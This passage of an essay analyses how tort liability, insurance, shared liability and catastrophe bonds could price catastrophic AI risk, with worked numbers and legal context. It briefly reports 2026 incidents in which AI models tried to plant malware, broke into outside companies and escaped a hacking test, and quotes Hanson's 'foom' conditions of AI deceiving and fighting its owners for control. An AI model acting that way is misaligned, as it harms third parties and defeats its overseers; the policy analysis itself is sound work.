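x + p(x) · min(h, y).

The made-up developer's expected payment is therefore $5 billion a year, against $20 billion of expected harm. A $4 billion precaution would halve the risk, a benefit of $10 billion, but the developer turns it down because its own share of that benefit would be only $2.5 billion. The developer would need $800 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

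The developer will also take on too many tasks. Each task causes $2 of expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only 50 cents of that. It therefore gains from a task that earns $1 after all other costs, even though the expected harm is twice that.

Some precautions have no financial value to a company that cannot pay full damages. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that this depends on whether a precaution reduces the probability of harm or its size. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cause $2 trillion in harm. An emergency shutdown system that halved the harm without making the catastrophe less likely would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year. But a $1 trillion judgment would still bankrupt the developer, so the system would save it nothing. Legal caps on liability have the same effect as limited assets.

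Companies seem to respond to these incentives. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that efforts to escape liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A court can take little from a small corporation. An AI company could similarly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

One remedy Shavell discusses is making the parent company pay, which courts can sometimes do. Another is to let only companies with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. But requiring developers to have $2 trillion in assets would also exclude companies that could afford $20 billion a year of expected harm.

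### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence can give a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes a stronger incentive to be careful. This is because taking reasonable care frees the company from liability altogether under negligence, but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability.

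These are the made-up developer's expected yearly costs if courts consider the $4 billion precaution part of reasonable care:

| | Takes the precaution | Omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4 billion + $2.5 billion = $6.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Negligence | $4 billion | $5 billion |

The developer omits the precaution under strict liability and takes it under negligence.

This advantage depends on a negligent developer paying for every catastrophe, including those that the precaution would not have stopped. But victims normally have to show that the negligence caused their harm. If courts could identify the half of catastrophes that the precaution would have prevented, and made the developer pay only for those, omitting the precaution would cost $2.5 billion and the developer would again omit it.

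To prove negligence, victims also have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil told Filan that this will be hard when nobody knows how to build a safe system. He also noted that courts consider only narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. A court would be similarly unlikely to find a developer negligent simply for releasing a model.

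Courts often judge care by what other companies do, but they can demand more. In 1932, an American court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although supplying them was not yet customary. But radios were cheap and everyone understood what they did. It is much harder to defend a precaution as obviously reasonable when the failure it guards against has never happened.

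Strict liability avoids disputes about whether a developer took enough care, because it applies either way. American courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating frontier AI development similarly. This would give a developer some reason to delay a risky release, but the incentive is limited because the developer can't pay more than its assets are worth.

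### Cases that never reach a payment

The developer would expect to pay $5 billion a year if victims always won. Suppose that half the time they could prove which system caused the catastrophe, and that in one out of five of those cases they could also prove negligence. The expected payment would fall to $500 million a year, and halving the risk would save the developer only $250 million a year.

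The managers who decide on precautions may care even less, since the company, not the managers, owes the damages, and they will probably have left before the catastrophe happens.

Even a developer with unlimited assets would pay no damages if a catastrophe left no working court to order them. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser disaster could still stop the legal system from working.

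### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In Weil's example, a system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, but a developer that released such a system couldn't have been sure that it would misbehave only in this limited way. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to cover the worse outcomes that the developer risked.

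His formula for one victim's punitive damages is

S = N · (C/T) · (e/ē).

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect, C is the victim's compensation, and T is the total collectable harm that the developer should have expected. The last term gives more weight to accidents that are closely related to the catastrophe. In it, e measures how much precautions against one type of accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and ē is the average of e over all types. If precautions that halve one type of accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, e is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, e is 0.2. At a refinery, vapour releases would count for much more than slips and cuts.

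For the made-up developer, N is $15 billion a year, which is a 1% chance of $1.5 trillion in harm it couldn't pay for. Suppose it also expects five smaller accidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm and all equally related to the catastrophe. It would owe $3 billion in punitive damages for each accident. If the $4 billion precaution halved both the number of accidents and the risk of catastrophe, it would save the developer $7.5 billion in punitive damages as well as the original $2.5 billion. The total of $10 billion equals the precaution's full value to society and exceeds its cost, so the developer would take it.

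The obvious way to cheat is to prevent the smaller accidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. The formula has some protection against this. If the developer halves the number of accidents without reducing N, T also halves, and the damages for each remaining accident double. The protection fails if accidents become too rare:

| Smaller accidents expected per year | Punitive damages for each | Expected punitive payment per year |
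|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 0.1 | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| 0.01 | $1.5 trillion, of which the developer can pay $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 0 | none | nothing |

In theory, the scheme gives the full incentive as long as the developer expects at least one smaller accident about every 33 years. No accident has to have happened yet because, according to Weil, companies in principle only need to expect to be sued.

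But it is hard to imagine a court awarding $150 billion over an accident that did $10 million of harm. Weil also expects a system to be taken off the market once it has misbehaved, and suggests that juries could estimate T from the harm the system had done. The punitive damages would then total $15 billion, no matter how unlikely the accident had been. A developer that saw only a 1% chance of a smaller accident would expect to pay about $150 million a year, a hundredth of the intended amount.

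Weil told Filan he worries that companies will prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that the scheme wouldn't work very well if companies expected warning accidents to be rare.

In the test incidents of 2026, Mythos 5's attempt to plant malware on GitHub did no known harm, so there would probably have been nothing to sue over. The companies whose systems Anthropic's models broke into might have had a case. But a developer that could owe billions for such an intrusion would also have a strong reason not to make it public.

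Juries would also have to estimate N, and nobody has a tested way to do that for a failure this rare. Weil replies that their estimates can be rough as long as they aren't biased, because a company responds to the average amount it expects to pay. That seems right in theory, but a jury that put the yearly risk at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would award a hundredth as much, and nobody could tell from the developer's record which figure was correct.

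Existing American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 300 times. Weil thinks legislation is more likely than courts changing their position, and with a statute, companies could also know what to expect before the first accident.

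### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson, an economist, had suggested a similar scheme in 2023, in Hanson's *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that so much has to go wrong for this to happen that there should be many near misses for each complete disaster. He would make liability for such near misses strict, and set the damages at

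D = (M + H) · F^N.

H is the harm done, and lawmakers would choose the numbers M and F. N is the number of the following eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

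Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3 and an accident does $10 million of harm. The developer owes $180 million if two conditions apply and about $131 billion if all eight do.

Because of M, even a trivial injury could lead to a large penalty, but there is no penalty without an injury. Suppressing small accidents also defeats Hanson's formula more easily than Weil's. Under Hanson's formula, damages for each accident don't rise as accidents become rarer, so a developer that halves the number of accidents halves its expected payment, even if a catastrophe is as likely as before.

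Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In his interview with Filan, Weil objected that the formula gives all eight conditions equal weight and that several are matters of degree. The formula also covers only some catastrophes, since an AI that helped someone make a pathogen might meet hardly any of the conditions.

### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The scheme doesn't depend on smaller accidents. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies that fail.

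Suppose there are five developers like the made-up one, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The one responsible would pay $500 billion, and the other four would pay $375 billion each. Each developer would expect to pay $5 billion a year for its own catastrophes and $15 billion for its rivals', so together the five would cover the whole expected harm.

This doesn't directly change what a developer gains from its own care. The $4 billion precaution still saves it only $2.5 billion, while its rivals save $7.5 billion between them. The rivals would have to contribute at least $1.5 billion toward the precaution or force the developer to take it. Friedman expects them to do something like this through safety agreements, outside audits and shared research, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make it easier. The nuclear industry's mutual inspections show that such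 cooperation can work, but nuclear utilities weren't competing for the same customers.

Friedman proposes that riskier companies pay a larger share of the excess, with risk estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly reflect company size, so a developer that adopted an expensive safeguard would owe no less unless the formula also accounted for safeguards.

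Shared liability can work even when no smaller harm has ever occurred, because companies would owe money for the catastrophe itself. But for it to work, they would still have to believe beforehand that a catastrophe was possible. Friedman notes that the scheme also does little if courts rarely find the first company liable. And a catastrophe could reduce the value of every AI company at once. If it halved the other four developers' assets, they could pay only $1 trillion, leaving victims $500 billion short.

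Pooling several companies' assets raises the limit on what can be paid, but the total could still be too little to cover a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than six times what all five developers could pay together.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has had special liability rules for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A revised directive applies from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares a company that sells an AI tool to a kettle manufacturer, which has to pay for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. While the company still controls the software, it can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update. Member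 states have to write the directive into national law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

The directive holds companies liable without proof of fault, but only for certain kinds of harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers damage to private property and data, but not to data used for professional purposes. If an agent erased a hospital's records, patients who suffered as a result could claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of the lost data.

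Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their harm, although a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules no longer let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects. However, a company can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for a failure that had never appeared in tests or usage data. Better methods of estimating rare failures would make the defence harder to use.

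The European Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the calls for new legislation after the year's incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back.

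The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed one in September 2025, but Congress hasn't passed it. Most claims therefore depend on state law, under which victims usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. To prove a design defect, they often have to describe a reasonable alternative design, which raises the same difficulty as naming a precaution. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead.

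Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't let victims sue for violations and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Federal legislation could override state liability law, and Weil wants any new safety statute to say explicitly that it leaves that law in place.

### Harms the company can pay for

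Liability works much better for accidents that wouldn't bankrupt the company. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. The hypothetical developer could pay for an accident that size in full, so if courts held it liable, it would have reason to take every cost-justified precaution against one.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. He thought it extremely unlikely that one would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was less confident about start-ups, including Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion, far less than when it later went public. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that competition and overconfidence were bigger problems for the industry than limited assets. He chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers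 will cover. A company that could survive such a judgment might still be unable to pay for a $2 trillion catastrophe.

The evidence that liability makes products safer is mixed. Some of the research Trout cites found little or no effect, perhaps because customers already demand safe products. He expects liability to matter more when the victims are strangers, who lack that influence over the company. Even then, the threat of damages doesn't always work. It did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill, though BP could afford to pay for it.

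Liability for ordinary accidents can also reduce the risk of catastrophe if the same precaution prevents both. Suppose the made-up developer also has a 4% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and its $4 billion precaution would halve that risk too. The precaution would then save the developer another $2 billion a year, for a total of $4.5 billion, which would make it worth taking.

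Penalties for medium-sized accidents may be the most practical use of liability for companies that don't take catastrophe seriously. *Foom Liability* (2023), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor to Hanson's piece of the same title, guesses that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive. Its author worries mainly about developers that are overconfident about safety but would still respond to possible penalties for medium-sized accidents. Such a company might dismiss the idea that its agents could cause a global disaster, but still spend money to stop them from wrecking a bank's records.

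## Insuring a loss that has no history

A company can buy liability insurance to cover damages it might owe, up to a limit. The company pays a premium every year, whether or not an accident happens. If the premium rises with the risk, it gives the company a reason to be careful from the first year, which nothing does for rare AI catastrophes, according to premise 4. But insurers normally calculate premiums from past claims, and a catastrophe that has never happened has produced none.

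### How an insurer sets a premium

Apart from the insurer's running costs, a premium has three parts. The first is the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The second is an allowance in case the insurer has misjudged that chance. The third is the cost of capital. Some years bring more claims than average, so the insurer needs a reserve from investors, who want a return for risking their money. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

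Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, and the claims are independent. It expects ten claims a year, worth $100 million. A one-in-200 year brings 19 claims, worth $190 million. Let E be the expected claims, L the claims in the bad year, K the capital and r the return that investors want. Premiums bring in E + rK, and together with the capital they have to cover L:

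E + rK + K = L, so K = (L − E)/(1 + r).

If investors want a 10% annual return, the insurer needs about $82 million of capital, which costs it $8 million a year. Each customer pays about $108,000, of which $100,000 is the expected loss.

A car insurer can estimate the chance of a claim from millions of past accidents, but an insurer of something new has to guess. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, so expected claims stay at $100 million. But the insurer will face either about one claim a year or about 19, and a one-in-200 year now means about 30 claims. The allowance for uncertainty pays for the extra capital needed to cover such a year. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because if the guess is wrong, it is wrong for every customer.

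### A thousand policies on one model

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the model costs every one of them $10 million. Each customer's risk is the same as before, but the insurer's is very different:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $190 million | $10 billion |
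| Capital needed | $82 million | $9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $8 million | $900 million |
| Premium per policy | about $108,000 | $1 million |

These losses are correlated, meaning that a shared cause makes many policyholders suffer them at once. The insurer has in effect sold a single $10 billion policy, so it has to charge ten times the expected loss. Another thousand customers on the same model would double the possible loss without making it less likely.

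Most real risks lie between these extremes. If the losses of any two customers have a correlation of ρ, then n policies spread the risk only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, measured by the variance of the average claim. At a correlation of 0.05, a thousand policies spread the risk about as well as 20 independent ones, and a million policies would spread it hardly any better.

The made-up developer's catastrophe has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. For that risk, the same formula gives a premium of $200 billion a year and a capital requirement of $1.8 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion between them.

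### What insurers exclude

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are now ending this "silent" cover, as they did with hacking losses about twenty years ago. It gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire faulty production run, so that one defect leads to thousands of identical claims.

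Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three forms:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
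|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and completed work |

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and the regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI. AIG says it has no current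 plans to use its exclusion. Jergler notes that nobody will know how common the exclusions are until customers renew their policies. Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

So far, insurers are reacting more to losses they fear than to claims they have paid. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, describes "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An industry study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that nobody designed for them (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and a way to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry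 May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

Silent cover may help victims, but it doesn't encourage customers to be careful, because their premiums don't reflect the risk. It can also fail to pay out. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that security officers were afterwards advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

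### Cover for AI users and for AI developers

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI to businesses that use it or build products with it. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers losses from invented facts and other poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million, but only to customers whose AI agents pass tests against its safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter.

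*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's risk from records of the individual tasks it does for each customer. Insurers can learn to price wrong refunds and deleted files this way, because there will be plenty of them. But they can't use these records to calculate a rate for a disaster that appears in none of them.

Model developers have much larger risks to insure. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company set money aside for losses, but it leaves most of the risk with the same shareholders unless it buys reinsurance.

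A $300 million policy would cover 0.015% of the hypothetical developer's $2 trillion catastrophe. Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers also limit what their business customers can claim. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but they don't bind injured people who never agreed to them.

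### What CSIS proposes

CSIS explains insurers' reluctance with a nine-part test of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner devised in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the test to generative AI in 2025 and found that it fails three parts outright: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too hard to predict, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI. Losses from AI mistakes and misuse have already ranged from about 800 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada lost over a chatbot's error, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic lost.

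CSIS makes four proposals:

- The federal government should collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, as NASA does for aviation, and a new law should make reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure compulsory.
- State and federal officials should agree how broad AI exclusions may be, and insurers should have to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress should prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, above layers that insurers and the AI industry pay for.
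- Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers know what they are covering.

The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the study. Weil has objected that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that licensing verifiers and barring them from owning shares in the companies they check would prevent this. Even if these measures work, verifiers will still need some way to estimate the chance of a failure nobody has seen.

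The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will develop. They may well be right about ordinary losses. CSIS argues that if the fears are exaggerated, the government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee is worth something to a company even in years when it pays nothing, and it can encourage the company to take more risk.

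### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

A company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and its strength depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Spending $3 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $5 million of expected harm. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, the company has these choices:

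| | Yearly premium | What the precaution saves the company | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $0.5 million | No |
| Full cover, priced on inspected risk | $10 million, or $5 million with the precaution | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, priced on revenue | $10 million either way | Nothing | No |

A premium based on revenue removes even the weak incentive the company had without insurance. But it also makes the company pay $10 million a year for a risk that would otherwise cost it only $1 million in expected damages, so the company may do less of the dangerous activity, or stop.

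Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, relies partly on this effect. He accepts that moral hazard exists, but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where companies already had poor incentives. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing for it, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all the protection. AI developers similarly neglect safety research that their rivals could copy, and bankruptcy limits what each could lose. Trout also expects the developer most willing to race ahead to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers aren't part of the developers' race for customers, and the law makes them hold capital against rare losses.

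Advocates of copying nuclear law want AI developers to have strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. Exclusive liability would put the whole claim on the developer instead of spreading it among suppliers and customers, which would give one insurer a clear reason to monitor one company. Limited liability would keep the required cover small enough for insurers to sell. One version of the proposal would also apply to events that could easily have become catastrophes, giving insurers some claims to learn from before the first disaster.

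Trout's best evidence is that nuclear insurers in the 1970s, with very little data, estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. He says this was of the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of once in 20,000. The example is impressive, but 70 reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in less than six years, so experience could soon correct a bad estimate, which it could not do for a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance.

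### The experience of cyber insurance

In 2012, American officials hoped that insurance would improve companies' computer security. Insurers would use claims data to learn which precautions worked, then offer discounts to customers who took them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this largely failed. Most insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security saved the customer little or nothing. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers and forced them to raise premiums sharply.

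Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems change quickly and are harder to inspect. They want governments to require tests, audits and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers. Insurers can also make it harder to learn from accidents. Trout describes cases in which insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

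Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly require precautions such as a second login step. AI insurers could also attack a customer's system to test it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the market's success, but he agrees with the sceptics that it will need government help.

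Competition among insurers may explain much of the difference between the two industries. Cyber insurers competed on price, and one that demanded expensive inspections could lose business to one that didn't. American nuclear plants, by contrast, buy their liability insurance from a single pool. In his longer paper, Trout therefore favours a compulsory scheme with one specialised insurer for the main AI developers, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would cover only catastrophes, and developers could not use a captive instead. A mutual could inspect its members and spread good practice, but it would have trouble collecting money from them if they all lost value after an AI disaster.

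### The Price-Anderson Act

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to carry private liability insurance, with government cover above it. Amendments in 1975 also made them share the cost of one another's accidents. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers for ordinary commercial reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
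| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first layer works like ordinary insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* explains that the $500 million limit covers the site's lifetime and doesn't renew each year. If every accident used up the full limit, the premium would pay for one accident per site about every 450 years, before the insurers' costs.

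Owners pay nothing into the second layer until the cost of an accident at any plant exceeds the first. Each would then owe the same amount per reactor, however safe its plant was. eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, the federal rules, limit payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so paying the full contribution would take about seven years. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow.

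No accident has yet reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, including money they advanced to families who left their homes.

The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers, assesses which plants are dangerous without waiting for claims. According to its *Engineering*, the pool's engineers and radiation specialists inspect plants and review unusual events, planned equipment changes, emergency plans, releases of radioactive material, workers' radiation protection and the transport of nuclear materials. They also evaluate new reactor designs before anyone has operated them. The pool's *Engineering for Safety* says that the inspections inform its pricing and supplement those of the government regulator and the industry's own institute. Because all three inspect the same plants, it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement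 came from the insurers.

Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because owners don't pay for damage above it. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of harm above the limit. Its owner then gets free protection worth $5 million a year, several times the premium for the first layer of insurance.

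Supporters reply that the system pays victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. Even without a cap, an owner would stop paying once it went bankrupt, so the cap weakens incentives only if the owner could have paid more. The second layer may even improve incentives, because it gives every owner a reason to care about other owners' plants.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

CSIS prefers the Price-Anderson structure to the American backstop for terrorism insurance because it has the industry pay before the government does. According to CSIS, the AIUC-led study sketched a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A pool of $30 billion would still cover only 1.5% of the made-up developer's catastrophe. European law has lower limits for nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes Paris Convention minimums of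 €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

Anyone who copies these schemes has to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS observes that everyone knows where the reactors are, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could also lead to disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who spent years disagreeing over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion loss from a 2017 cyberattack.

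The comparison works better for developers, since only a few companies build frontier models and an insurer could inspect all of them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers also pass the risk of rare disasters on to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the business that wants protection pays them high yearly coupon payments. If a specified disaster happens before the bond ends, some or all of the money goes toward the cost of the disaster. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. The separate company already holds the money, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer surviving the disaster.

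AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. The likely buyers are hedge funds and other large investors that already buy bonds against hurricanes and earthquakes. The article considers three kinds of trigger:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This identifies the right company but could take years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set amount. This pays quickly, but the event may not be a real catastrophe.
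- AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's incentive.

A bond could combine these, for example by setting money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability.

To set the coupon, AI Frontiers assumes investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. It adds four to six times that amount as a reward for uncertainty, which gives a yearly coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the article, cover could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators make it compulsory and investors gain confidence.

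The 2% is an assumption, and several years of experience would hardly test it. If the trigger has a 2% chance of occurring each year, a five-year bond has a 90% chance of ending without a payout. If the true yearly chance is 0.1%, the bond has a more than 99% chance of ending without one. Investors in hurricane bonds have better evidence, because modellers can combine a long record of storms with the physics of how they form. For AI, the article proposes an index of each developer's safety, built from outside tests and audits. Such an index could rank developers without showing whether the riskiest has a yearly chance of one in 50 or one in 5,000.

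AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger, or because they would probably lose money on the bonds just as their AI shares collapsed. The article suggests they could offset those losses by also betting against technology shares.

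The bonds would also give developers only a small incentive to become safer. If a developer with $100 million of cover lowered its coupon from 14% to 10% by doing so, it would save $4 million a year, a thousandth of the $4 billion that the made-up developer's precaution costs.

### What evidence each scheme would need

Different schemes need to know different things about a failure that has never happened:

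| Scheme | What somebody has to estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cover for businesses that use AI | How often ordinary losses occur, and how many customers one fault could hit | Incident reports, task records, and lists of which customers use which model |
| Compulsory cover for developers | Each developer's chance of a catastrophe, and how much a precaution lowers it | Inspections, near misses and estimates of rare failures |
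| Shared payments after an accident | How much the industry could pay, and what counts as a catastrophe | Company accounts and a clear legal definition |
| Catastrophe bonds | The chance that the trigger occurs before the bond ends | Simulations, safety tests and any earlier events that met the trigger |

CSIS's incident database would help most with ordinary losses, because reports could soon show how often they happen. For catastrophes, it would help mainly by recording near misses. A bond could use near misses too, if it paid out after an event more common than the disaster itself. Several AI intrusions into outside companies happened in 2026, so investors could estimate the chance of another one better than the chance of a $2 trillion loss. But the bond would then pay out for many events that did little harm.

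A layer of coverage funded after an accident, like the second one in the Price-Anderson Act, is easier to set up because nobody has to agree on a probability beforehand. But like Friedman's shared liability, it encourages care only in companies that think a catastrophe is possible.

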